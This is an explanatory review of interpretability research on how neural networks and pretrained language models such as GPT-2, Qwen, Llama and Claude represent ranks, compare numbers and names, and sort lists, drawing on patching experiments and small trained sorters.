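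Singh explains the line with a small optimisation problem. Suppose the network gives each item a score, which is how far the item's vector extends along one fixed direction, and places one item before another if its score is lower. Training on neighbours requires each pair of neighbouring scores to differ by at least some margin, γ. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large parameters, favours the shortest vectors that meet this requirement. Any part of a vector at right angles to the scoring direction adds length without helping, so it disappears. A gap wider than γ also adds length, so every gap shrinks to γ. For N items numbered from 0, the result is:

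score of item i = γ × (i - (N - 1)/2)

score of item j - score of item i = γ × (j - i)

With five items and a margin of 1, the scores are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. Neighbours differ by 1 and the two end items differ by 4, even though the network never saw those two together in training. The distance effect follows from subtracting the scores.

The trained networks don't match this exactly, because their end items sit further out than equal gaps would put them. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but the optimisation problem already includes that fact and still gives equal gaps, so the cause must be something it leaves out. The networks can learn to arrange the items by rank along a line, but they don't reliably keep that arrangement. As training continues, the vectors become less orderly and accuracy on distant pairs falls, and Singh reports the results from when that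 accuracy was highest. Networks trained without weight decay never formed the line.

Singh also looked for ordered vectors in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation with rank was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months, which don't fit well on a line because January follows December. Words for sizes, from "tiny" to "gigantic", fell in between. Each kind of item had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. If names follow the same pattern, a model would need a separate direction for the alphabet, and we would learn little about how it compares Clara and Brian by finding its direction for numbers. Singh didn't edit the pretrained model's vectors, so it isn't clear that the model uses these orders.

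### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Attempts to trace a comparison through a pretrained model go back to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). When completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small on average assigned 81.7 percentage points more probability to the valid endings than to the invalid ones.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while leaving other routes through the network unchanged. They took the replacement activations from prompts in which the start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, so its contribution shows up as an error. They found seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, that attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the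 MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, valid endings still led by 72.7 points. When they reversed the arrangement, invalid endings led by 36.6 points.

No single neuron in these MLPs can compute greater-than. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of support across the possible end years, and the start year changes only its strength. The correct pattern has to change shape, because the cutoff between valid and invalid years moves with the start year. Several neurons together can produce this change, and the ten most important ones in layer 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than.

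The evidence for ranks in GPT-2 is weaker. The start years appeared in order in the vectors that the MLPs receive, but performance barely changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the directions that showed this order. When they removed everything that a linear readout could recover about the year from the heads' outputs, the lead fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. They couldn't rule out that the circuit is a lookup table, in which the heads pass on the start year and the MLPs favour the years stored as later than it.

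The circuit also seems specific to favouring later years. When a prompt gave the year something ended and the question was when it started, GPT-2 used the same circuit and still favoured later years. A comparison variable should be useful for both questions. The task is also an odd test of this view because the prompt contains only one of the two years, so the model has to favour a range of answers rather than rank two given items.

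Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the same task with a newer tool. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a network that imitates the model's MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers picked out the features that mattered most for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested which end years each feature favoured across about 100 start years.

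Many of these features were recognisably involved in greater-than, but they were less tidy than Hanna and colleagues' neurons. One of the most influential mostly favoured end years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it favoured 62 even after 90. Others were very narrow. One responded only to start years from 6 to 14 and favoured end years between about 10 and 30, and another responded only to 11. Some features had no obvious role in the task, such as one that favoured even end years after odd start years.

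Goodfire notes that the narrowest features look like special-case lookups. That fits the lookup-table explanation, but choosing features from a single prompt about 1711 favors those specific to 11. Some of the differences may also come from the transcoder, which only approximates the MLPs. Narrow features don't rule out a general comparison either, because later neurons may combine them.

### How Qwen compares two numbers

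Hindupur and colleagues describe such a combination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly identifies the larger number in every pair of different two-digit numbers. For example, the model might be prompted for the maximum of 60 and 10.

By layer 13, the vector at "60" encodes the number's size along a single direction. The vectors for different numbers lie on a curve, so one direction doesn't fully capture their arrangement, but moving a vector along that direction is usually enough to change the model's answer.

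In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the size of 60 to the position of 10. It attends to the first number whatever its value, so it transports the number without judging it. It also writes the size along a new direction, almost at right angles to the one that encodes the second number. This matters because the model adds the two together. If both sizes lay along the same direction, the vector would hold only their sum, and 60 followed by 10 would look the same as 10 followed by 60. With separate directions, the part of the vector that matters is:

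shared representation = f(first number) × direction 1 + g(second number) × direction 2

Here f and g turn each number into a size, not necessarily in equal steps. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane in the 3,584-dimensional vector space. A line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. When Hindupur and colleagues set the two coordinates by hand, the model's choice of number changed as the plane predicts.

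The MLP neurons then compare the numbers in two stages. In layer 14, each neuron covers part of the plane. Some respond when the numbers fall in a certain range or are close together, and others compare them only within a limited range. In layer 15, neurons combine these local results and, across the full range, respond one way when the second number is larger and the other way when it is smaller. Several of these neurons write to a single direction in the residual stream, which takes roughly one value for each outcome.

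Of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 that seemed especially important, six in each layer. All 12 were among the top 20 both in tests that changed the first number and in tests that changed the second. Patching the plane was much less effective when the researchers held these neurons at their unpatched values.

### Why the patched model answers 3

The patching experiments use pairs of prompts that differ in one number. The patch from the prompt with 60 and 10 into the prompt with 3 and 10 succeeds if the model's answer changes from 10 to 3.

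The patch makes the model select the first number, but the model retrieves that number from the base prompt, so it writes 3. If the patch carried the answer itself, the model would write 60. Qwen must therefore handle the choice between the numbers separately from the digits it writes.

But the model would answer 3 whether the patch carried a finished comparison, a winning position, or only the size of 60. With only the size, it would compare 60 with 10, conclude that the first number is larger, and write 3. The researchers saw this effect in practice: when they patched only the size direction at the first number, from a prompt with 99 and 61 into one with 12 and 61, the model answered 12.

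The table gives the IIA for each patch over 400 held-out pairs of prompts. A patch succeeds if the model's answer begins with the first digit of the number that the patch should make the model choose.

| Patch | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the first number, layer 13 | 0.940 | not tested |
| Whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 0.072 | not tested |
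| First number's direction, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| Second number's direction, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Plane, layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole vector at the second number, layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Result direction, layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

The zeros are expected, since patching the size of a number that is the same in both prompts changes nothing. The scores for the plane are this experiment's strongest evidence for ranks. Patching its two dimensions works almost as well as patching all 3,584, so nearly everything that decides the answer at that point lies in the plane.

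Scoring the whole number instead of just its first digit hardly changes the plane's scores, but the whole vector's score falls from 0.985 to 0.115 when the second number differs. The vector sits at the number's last digit, so patching all of it copies that digit too, while the plane carries the number's size without the digit. In one example, the source had 55 and 70, the base had 55 and 33, and patching the whole vector made the model answer 30, with the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70.

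It is harder to explain why, at the first number, patching a single direction succeeds 94% of the time but patching the whole vector, which includes that direction, succeeds only 7% of the time. Something else in the vector must work against the change. Hindupur and colleagues found the direction with distributed alignment search, which can pick up a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. However, a second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction with the same IIA. They also tie the account to particular heads and neurons, which a shortcut would be less likely to match. They claim only that these parts are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

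### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen stores a yes/no flag at each number after the first, recording whether that number is the largest so far, rather than storing the largest number itself and updating it.

| List | Flag at the second number | Flag at the third number | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | yes | yes | 80 |
| 40, 70, 55 | yes | no | 70 |
| 90, 50, 80 | no | no | 90 |

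The model computes the flag at the third number after two heads in layer 14 copy the first and second numbers to that position. It adds all three sizes together there, along separate directions, and MLP neurons compare them much as they do for two numbers. When the flag is "no", it doesn't show which earlier number is larger. For example, the lists 40, 70, 55 and 90, 50, 80 both have "no" at the third number, so the model has to combine that flag with the one at the second number.

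It does this at the last token of the prompt, where a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Two directions in the resulting vector encode whether the answer is first, second or third, and patching them shifts the logits as much as patching the whole vector. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model looks for the last flag set to yes, which gives the right answer in the first two lists above. In the third, neither flag is set to yes, so the model chooses the first number by default, although it also computes at the third number's position whether the first is the maximum.

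How the head finds the right number is still unknown. If the head does most of the selecting, this part of the account is close to the view that attention selects the item. The three-number evidence is also weaker. Many of the patches shifted the logits without changing the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues had to use position recovery instead of IIA.

### Comparisons in other model families

A detailed account of one model may not apply to others. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a student research workshop paper, compared four Qwen models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All six answered questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy.

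Researchers swapped the two numbers to turn a "yes" prompt into a "no" prompt, then patched each attention head at the final token and measured how much of the logit difference it recovered. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 recovered the most, at 0.37 and 0.20, while the next best recovered 0.07. Pushing either head's output along its main direction shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no" roughly in proportion to the size of the push. The other Qwen models also had one or two leading heads in the middle or later layers.

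Bhardia and colleagues then projected the models' vectors onto the two directions in which the vectors varied most. In the Qwen models, the "yes" and "no" prompts were mixed before the layer with the leading heads and separate after it. In Llama, they had separated by layer 13, two layers before its leading head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before its leading head in layer 25. The researchers conclude that Qwen models compute the comparison in a few heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many components and start earlier.

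The contrast is less clear in the head scores. Gemma has no leading head, as its top two score 0.08 and 0.07. But Llama's top two recover 0.23 and 0.09, a larger gap than the 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The case for treating Llama differently therefore depends mainly on where the prompts separate in a projection onto two directions, which can miss information that lies along others.

The leading heads in the Qwen models might copy a comparison that the model has already made elsewhere, since heads copy information between positions. Bhardia and colleagues argue instead that these heads help to create the comparison, because the prompts don't separate before the heads act. Hindupur and colleagues' results make the copying explanation plausible. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, they found the comparison at the second number's position in layers 14 and 15. Bhardia and colleagues'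 leading head in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18, so it could be copying the finished result to the end of the prompt. If so, neurons compute the comparison in both cases, and the models may differ more in how they move the result than in how they compute it.

### When two ranks are enough

Evidence for ranks is easily mistaken for evidence of a comparison variable, because two ranks in the same vector already determine the order. On Qwen's plane, a weighted difference between the two coordinates is enough to tell which number is larger. A probe could learn to compute this difference from the layer 14 vector, and so identify the larger number even if no neuron in the model had yet compared the two.

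Singh explains the small networks using ranks alone. The network subtracts one item's score from the other's and answers according to the sign, without storing "A comes before B" anywhere. Scores differ more for distant pairs, which produces the symbolic distance effect, so the effect supports ranks but gives no reason to add a comparison variable. If the answer depended only on a variable with two values, the network should be equally confident about near and distant pairs, though a comparison based on noisy ranks could still make it more confident about distant ones. El-Shangiti and colleagues' edits don't show whether the model stores a comparison either, because changing Messi's birth year should change the answer even if the model goes straight from the two years to "yes" or "no". For birth and death years, they could also predict the yes/no answer almost perfectly from the last token's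 vector, but the model is about to write its answer at that point, so the vector may encode only the answer.

A separate comparison variable should not depend on the size of the gap. It should have the same value for 60 and 10, which differ by 50, as for 31 and 15, which differ by 16. The result direction in Qwen's layer 15 comes close to this, since its values fall into two groups. A weighted difference between sizes would vary with the gap, so the neurons must do something more to produce two groups. The freezing experiment supports this, because the plane patch depends heavily on those neurons. This is the best evidence so far that a pretrained model computes a comparison instead of only holding two ranks.

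Hindupur and colleagues found the result direction using pairs in which the first number differs. Its IIA is 1.000 on those pairs but only 0.655 on pairs in which the second number differs. A single variable that carried the whole comparison should work equally well in both cases, so later layers may also use other information, perhaps including the ranks themselves.

The other complication is that some information about the first number must reach the second by an earlier route that the step-by-step account leaves out. Head 14 doesn't copy the first number across until layer 14. But when Hindupur and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes the second number in layer 13, the direction they found partly encoded which number was larger, which depends on both numbers. They used a different method to avoid this.

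Even a variable with two clearly separated values might represent the position of the answer rather than a comparison. Every prompt in the study by Hindupur and colleagues asks for the maximum before giving the numbers, so the larger number is always the answer, and the direction in layer 15 could hold either the comparison or the winning position. The same ambiguity arises when every name question asks for the first in the alphabet. Patching from a maximum prompt into a minimum prompt would separate the two.

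## The view that attention selects the item without a stored comparison

A model can pick the smallest of several items without storing how any two of them are ordered. An attention head could score each item by its rank, with the smallest scoring highest, put most of its weight on the item with the highest score, and copy that item to the output. The model would still represent ranks, since the scores depend on them, but it would have no variable for whether one item comes before another.

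### Writing a sorted list with attention

Suppose a small transformer reads the list 7, 3, 9, 5, followed by a marker that tells it to write the same numbers in order. It has just written 3, so the next number should be 5. An attention head computes one vector, the query, from the current position, and another vector, a key, from each earlier position. The product of the query and a key is that position's score, so a score can depend on both the last number written and the number in the list. The head then converts the scores into weights:

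weight of item i = exp(score of item i) / sum of exp(score) over all items

Suppose also that, after training, numbers no larger than the last one written get a very low score, and each remaining number gets a score equal to the negative of its value.

| Item | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | very low | about 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | -5 | 0.0067 | 0.87 |
| 7 | -7 | 0.0009 | 0.12 |
| 9 | -9 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

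The head copies the numbers to the current position in proportion to its attention weights, so 5 gets the highest logit and the model writes it. At the next step, the same rule excludes 3 and 5 and gives 7 the most weight. The network sorts the list without storing the result of comparing 5 with 7.

The method works less well on numbers that are close together. If the list had a 6 instead of the 7, the weights would be 0.72 on 5 and 0.27 on 6. Making the scores steeper helps. Doubling every score in the original example raises the weight on 5 to 0.98.

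### Whether the score is already a comparison

One reply is that the network compares the numbers inside the attention head. To exclude 3 and keep 7, the head needs a score that depends on whether the listed number is larger than the one just written. The weights also depend on how the remaining numbers compare. The ratio of the weight on 5 to the weight on 7 is exp(7 - 5), or about 7.4, and this ratio depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

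A study of a pretrained model gives this reply some support. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found heads at the colour word whose scores for "banana" are higher when the colour fits, and other heads whose scores are higher when it doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then match it against the word in the question. Replacing yellow with red in the inputs to the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

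These heads test whether two things match, not which comes first. They also store the result in the residual stream, where later layers use it to answer yes or no. In the sorting example, the head instead uses the comparison immediately to copy a number and leaves no separate record of it.

The reply is therefore right that attention compares, but the two views still lead to different predictions. If attention selects the number, a patch to the head's output should transfer the number itself, and no patch should transfer "the first is smaller" to another list. An experimenter could also change only the key at 7 so that it gets the score a 4 would get. The head should then attend to that position and copy the number there, so the network should output 7.

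### What one-layer sorters learn

Qi and Zhong found almost exactly this procedure in a network with one attention head and no MLP that sorted lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 14. They tabulated the score for every combination of last-written number and listed number, and found that the head mostly attended to numbers larger than the last one written and favoured the smallest of these. They also calculated what each number would contribute if the head attended to it alone, and found that it mainly raised its own logit.

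The network sorted all 3,003 possible sets of numbers correctly, but its scores were less orderly for cases that were rare in training. The largest gap between neighbours in these lists is six, and only nine of the sets contain a gap that large. The attention head sometimes gave more weight to the number the network had just written than to one six higher. The network was least confident on the list of 0 and the numbers from 6 to 14.

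Repeated numbers break the procedure. After writing the first 3 from the list 3, 3, 5, the network should write 3 again, but the rule excludes it. A network that could look in both directions learned a method that avoids this problem. If k is the number of items that come earlier in the sorted list, the logit of each possible answer x is roughly:

score of x = (k + 0.5) × x - sum of (x - item) over the listed items smaller than x

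For the second item in the sorted version of the list 7, 3, 9, 5, k is 1. The scores are 4.5 for 3, 5.5 for 5, 4.5 for 7 and 1.5 for 9, so the network writes 5. For the list 3, 3, 5, the scores are 4.5 for 3 and 3.5 for 5, so it correctly writes 3 again.

In this second method, the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the listed numbers instead of selecting one. Each number lowers the logits of answers larger than itself. As k increases, the head also attends more to the marker at the start of the text, which favours larger answers. The network selects an answer only after adding up these contributions, so a head that attends to every item equally can still help to sort them.

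This may also explain why Qi and Zhong's backward-looking networks did worse than those that could look both ways. When they trained a backward-looking network on lists with repeats, it seemed to mix the two methods and sorted 96.8% of a difficult set of lists correctly. Given a list with six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. When they stopped the head from using the last number written, accuracy rose to 100%. They suggest that the first method is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat.

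Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer network with two attention heads, also without an MLP, to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. It learned to sort within about a hundred training steps, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later each head copied separate ranges, a change Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. A measure of model complexity fell during this change, even without weight decay.

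The network developed copy-suppression when trained on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. One head still copied the numbers it attended to, while the other lowered their logits. Attention to an item therefore does not always make the network more likely to write it. For example, the second head could attend strongly to 7 and make 7 a less likely output.

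### Two ways to sort, depending on the random seed

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* reports that networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn to sort in different ways. The researchers trained networks with two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, on lists of 16 different numbers. All of the networks learned to sort such lists, but without the second attention head, some sorted as well as before and others almost never got a whole list right.

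The single-stage networks choose the next number only partly through attention. The first head gives noticeable weight to an average of 3.6 numbers, and the network can output the correct one even when another has more weight. The researchers suggest that the MLPs choose among these candidates. If so, attention narrows the options, and MLP neurons could still make the final comparison.

Attention is much more precise in the two-stage networks. Their second head gives the most weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for their first head. The researchers think the first head can give the second an upper limit for its search. With 7, 3, 9, 5, for example, the first head might attend to 7 after the network has written 3, so the second would need to search only between 3 and 7. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a particular number, the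 second usually attended to a number between that one and the last one written. In many of these networks, the first head is enough when the next number is only one higher, while the second matters more for larger gaps.

The two-stage networks sorted lists much longer than 16 items almost perfectly, but the single-stage networks did not. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between numbers, which makes the right number harder to pick out. Single-stage networks failed on runs of consecutive numbers even when the list was short. Random training lists rarely contain such runs, so the networks could reach perfect accuracy in training despite this weakness.

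The researchers could control which solution the networks learned by changing the size of the starting weights. With both layers at a scale of 0.010, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Increasing the second layer's scale to 0.013 raised this to 100%, while increasing the first layer's to 0.012 lowered it to zero.

Finding which name comes first alphabetically is more like finding a minimum than sorting a list. When the same kind of network was trained to find the smallest number, the pattern reversed, and the single-stage networks performed better on longer lists. The two-stage networks performed worse when many numbers were close to the smallest, which is more common in longer lists.

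Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. When a list contains n copies of a number larger than the minimum, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies combined only if its score exceeds each copy's score by more than the natural logarithm of n. For example, if each number's score is its negative, 5 gets more attention than seven copies of 7 combined, but not eight.

### Sorting by swaps and sorting letters

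The networks above all write out a sorted list. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, instead trained small one-head transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping adjacent ones. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding each network for reaching the sorted order without showing it which swaps to make.

At the last position, the attention scores roughly followed the order of the numbers. In the larger networks that sorted six numbers, about 87% of pairs had scores in the right order, compared with 50% for random scores. In accurate networks that sorted eight numbers, 78% did. The networks also tended to swap the neighbours whose scores differed most. This rule predicted about 76% of their moves, and the swap they made was among the rule's top two choices over 90% of the time.

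In these networks, attention scores seem to work as ranks, and later parts of the network seem to subtract one score from another to choose a swap. This fits the reply that attention scores contain only part of the comparison, because the subtraction that determines the swap happens after the scores are computed. The evidence is correlational, and this subtraction rule doesn't account for about a quarter of the moves.

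Networks trained to alphabetise letters are closer to the name question. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* examined four types of network, each with an encoder that converts up to six letters into one or more vectors and a decoder that writes the letters in alphabetical order. The researchers replaced the encoder's output with vectors from a simple formula and checked whether the decoder still wrote the right list. A formula that treated the letters as an unordered collection worked reasonably well for all four types.

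If an encoder stores only which letters are present, the decoder has to order them, which it could do by picking the earliest remaining letter at each step. That would be consistent with selection by attention, although the experiment doesn't show how the decoder chooses. The encoders seemed to store some information about order too, because formulas that included it worked better for most types of encoder. For the standard transformer, the best formula tagged each letter with its place in the alphabetised list and gave a completely correct output 87% of the time, so some of the sorting may happen before the decoder writes anything. These networks also handled each letter as a separate item, so they never had to find the first letter of a name.

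### Filter heads in a large pretrained model

A large pretrained model can also select list items through attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", then asked it to find the fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads in the middle of the model's 80 layers attend to "Peach". The researchers saved these heads' queries and patched them into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases.

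Filter heads are attention heads that select the items in a list that meet a condition. The query encodes the condition, such as being a fruit, and each key encodes information about an item. When researchers patched the query and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The fruit query also worked when it came from a list with no fruit, so it wasn't simply encoding the answer.

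The model depends heavily on these heads. When the researchers disabled 79 of them, its accuracy on questions it normally answers correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads.

A similar mechanism could choose the alphabetically first name if the query favoured early letters and each key encoded the rank of its name's first letter. If each score were the negative of that rank, with B as 2 and C as 3, Brian would get a weight of 0.73 and Clara 0.27. Being first, unlike being a fruit, depends on the other items, so that relation would have to come from the competition between scores.

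The heads that find fruit probably don't select names by alphabetical order. Patching these heads succeeds 84% of the time for professions, but only 4% of the time when the question asks which word rhymes with another. The researchers tested only questions that the model normally gets right, so it must identify rhymes in some other way. They conclude that these heads select by meaning rather than by properties such as sound or the number of letters. Alphabetical order also depends on a word's form, so a model may need different heads or a different method for it.

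Questions such as "What is the first building from the list above?" are closer to ordering tasks, because the answer depends on which other buildings are in the list. Llama-70B answered 78% of these correctly, compared with 99% when only one item fitted the condition. When the filter heads for this task were disabled, the model correctly answered 13% of the questions it normally got right. But the heads' queries transferred poorly to other kinds of question, which suggests they mix the condition with information about the task.

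### Moving the question to the end

A model can mark the answer in advance only if it reads the question before the options. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and then listed the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. They found attention heads that attend to an option when its vector contains a feature for a correct answer. When they weakened this feature at 1945 and added it to a wrong option, the model chose that option.

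This explanation can't cover every multiple-choice question. If the options come first, the model processes "1945" before the question. It can't go back and mark "1945" as correct, so it has to identify the answer some other way. Even with the question first, whether an option is correct may depend on a later one. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock, paper, scissors, the model can't determine whether "rock" is correct until it has processed the other hand. Storing a rank for each hand wouldn't help, since each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

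Models can still do well when the question comes after the options. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Putting the options first can lower accuracy more in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions.

Three Llama models used nearly the same attention heads in both formats. Each model was tested on a type of question it could answer correctly at least 90% of the time in each format, and the heads compared were those that contributed most directly to the correct answer. If the same heads produce the answer when no option can carry a mark, such marks are probably not the only way the models choose.

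However, the same heads could use different information in each format. A head that copies the chosen letter might attend to a mark when the question comes first and to a matching property when it comes last. Heads that contribute directly to the answer also reveal little about earlier steps, where the model may make the choice.

Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such a difference. Llama-70B was correct 99.3% of the time whether the question came before or after the list, but patching the filter heads' queries had almost no effect when the question came first. To find out why, they replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text, which removed any information about the question. Accuracy on questions the model normally answered correctly fell to 46% with the question first, but was still 96% with the question last.

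They then added the mark to a different item, using vectors from a prompt in which that item was the answer. The model usually chose the marked item when the question came first, but the mark had little effect when the question came last. The order of the prompt changed how this model selected an item, even though its accuracy stayed the same. The two methods overlap somewhat, since filter-head queries from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time in question-last prompts.

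### The same test for names

For name sorting, the two formats could be "Which comes first in the alphabet: Clara, Brian?" and "Clara, Brian: which comes first in the alphabet?" Half the prompts should instead ask which name comes last, and none should include a worked example, so that the model can't guess the question before reading it.

If the question comes first, the model could already mark the answer at "Brian", but if the question comes last, the model could at most compare the names there.

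Replacing the vectors at both names with neutral ones would show what the model needs from those positions. The neutral vectors would keep each name's spelling, and its rank if the model always represents it, but would remove any comparison between the two names. The possible results would suggest different explanations:

- If accuracy falls only with the question first, the model probably compares the names as it reads them in that format and waits until the end in the other.
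- If it falls in both formats, the model probably compares the names, or at least works out their ranks, before it reaches the question.
- If it falls in neither, the model probably compares them at the end in both cases.

A comparison at the end could still happen in either attention heads or neurons. A head might attend only to Brian and copy the name, or several heads might bring both ranks to the last position, where neurons compare them. If attention selects the name, swapping the two names' keys should make the model answer Clara.

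The best evidence of a stored comparison comes from Hindupur and colleagues, whose prompts put the request for the maximum before the numbers. Qwen therefore already had the request when it processed the numbers, and Llama-70B marks items early in the same situation. The results don't show whether Qwen would still compare two numbers at the second one if the request came last.

### How far small sorters are evidence about pretrained models

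The trained sorters show that attention can select items by rank, but their design makes this solution more likely. Qi and Zhong's networks, and those of Urdshals and Urdshals, have no MLP neurons, so they can't compare numbers the way Qwen does. Some of the two-layer sorters, which do have MLPs, appear to use them to finish selecting the item.

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that small networks can reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. Their main example is copy-suppression, which other researchers had already found in GPT-2. The two cases are only partly alike, because GPT-2's suppressing head comes in a later layer than the copying head and makes the model less confident, while in the small sorting network both heads are in the same layer and suppression makes the network more confident.

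The small sorters also differ in method. With a range of 64 numbers, nearly all of the two-layer networks became single-stage, but with a range of 512, most became two-stage. With a range of 256, every network with vectors of length 32 became two-stage, and none with vectors of length 80 did. The method one sorter uses is therefore weak evidence about the method used by another with a different size or starting weights, and even weaker evidence about a model with billions of parameters.

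A model trained only to sort numbers can devote its representation of each number to sorting, but a pretrained language model's representation of "Clara" has to help it predict all kinds of text. The filter heads show that a pretrained model can use attention to select an item when meaning determines the answer. To select by alphabetical order this way, it would first need to represent each name's rank in a form that the head can score.

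## The view that answers come from remembered orders and list positions

A model could answer some ordering questions without comparing the items. Many lists nearly always appear in the same order in its training text, such as the planets from Mercury to Neptune. A model that has learned this order can place Venus before Mars without comparing their distances from the sun. A model could also use the order of items in the prompt. If asked which of Anna, Brian and Clara comes first in the alphabet, it could answer correctly by choosing the first name listed.

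### Reciting a list in its usual order

*The Canonical Order Problem* tested models by asking them to list the members of 37 sets, ranging from the six Nobel prize categories to 267 popes. Each set has a canonical order, the order in which people usually list it, such as alphabetical for the German states and chronological for US presidents. The researchers wrote the start of each answer and let the model continue. The start included no member of the set, the first member in the usual order, one random member, or several members in shuffled order.

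The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The F1 score, in percent, is high only if the model lists most of the set and adds few wrong members. Small sets have fewer than 15 members and large ones more than 50.

| Start of the answer | Small sets | Medium sets | Large sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No member | 92.5 | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| First member | 92.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
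| One random member | 90.1 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| Several shuffled members | 84.7 | 73.9 | 48.2 |

A shuffled start hurt performance most, especially on large sets. For example, after nine German states in random order, the model tended to leave out Bremen. Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS models showed the same tendency. The table doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that starting with the first member always works best, since Gemma did slightly better on small and medium sets with no start.

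To see where the order arises, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the vector after an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. They applied it to Gemma just before it wrote the next member, ranked the remaining members by score, and measured the correlation between this ranking and the usual order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and -1 means they are reversed.

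The starting member made almost no difference to the correlation until somewhere between layers 25 and 30 of 48. From layer 30, the correlation was about 0.5 when the answer started with the first member, and lower the later the starting member came in the list. It never became strongly negative, even when the answer started with the last member, so the model didn't seem to go through the list backwards from Neptune.

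After "Mercury", the other seven planets began to rise towards the top of the model's token scores around layer 20, and later layers put them in order. The researchers describe three phases, in which the model retrieves the members, sorts them and selects the next one.

The model may not be sorting in the second phase. If it has memorised the list, it should score Venus highest after Mercury, then Earth, then Mars, even if no part of it compares Venus with Earth. The researchers also used the logit lens only to read the vectors and didn't patch them, so they haven't shown that this order determines what the model writes next.

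The researchers also had the model list the Formula 1 world champions. When the answer started with Giuseppe Farina, the first champion, the model continued mostly in chronological order. When it started with Max Verstappen, the most recent, the model followed neither chronological nor reverse order and named fewer drivers. Even when it started with Farina, the model left out some champions whose names had scored high at several points but never highest.

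These prompts asked for a list rather than a comparison. They show that models reproduce familiar orders when the task doesn't require anything else. A model asked whether Farina or Verstappen won a title first might recall the order of champions, but it might also recall two dates and compare them, as the edits to people's birth years suggest.

### How common an order is in training text

*Embers of Autoregression* found that two models from 2023 were much less accurate at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. GPT-4 was almost equally accurate at sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. Reverse order shouldn't be much harder for a model that ranks words, because it could use the same ranks and start from the other end. The table compares accuracy with how often each order is mentioned in C4, a large collection of web pages.

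| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 95,942 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reverse alphabetical | 629 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Ascending numbers | 21,562 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Descending numbers | 31,378 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The researchers attribute the gap to frequency. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so they should do better at tasks that are common there. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mention ascending and descending numerical order about equally often. One of GPT-4's mistakes fits this explanation. In the middle of a list that was otherwise in reverse alphabetical order, it wrote "evergreen, exalted, flagrant", which is in alphabetical order.

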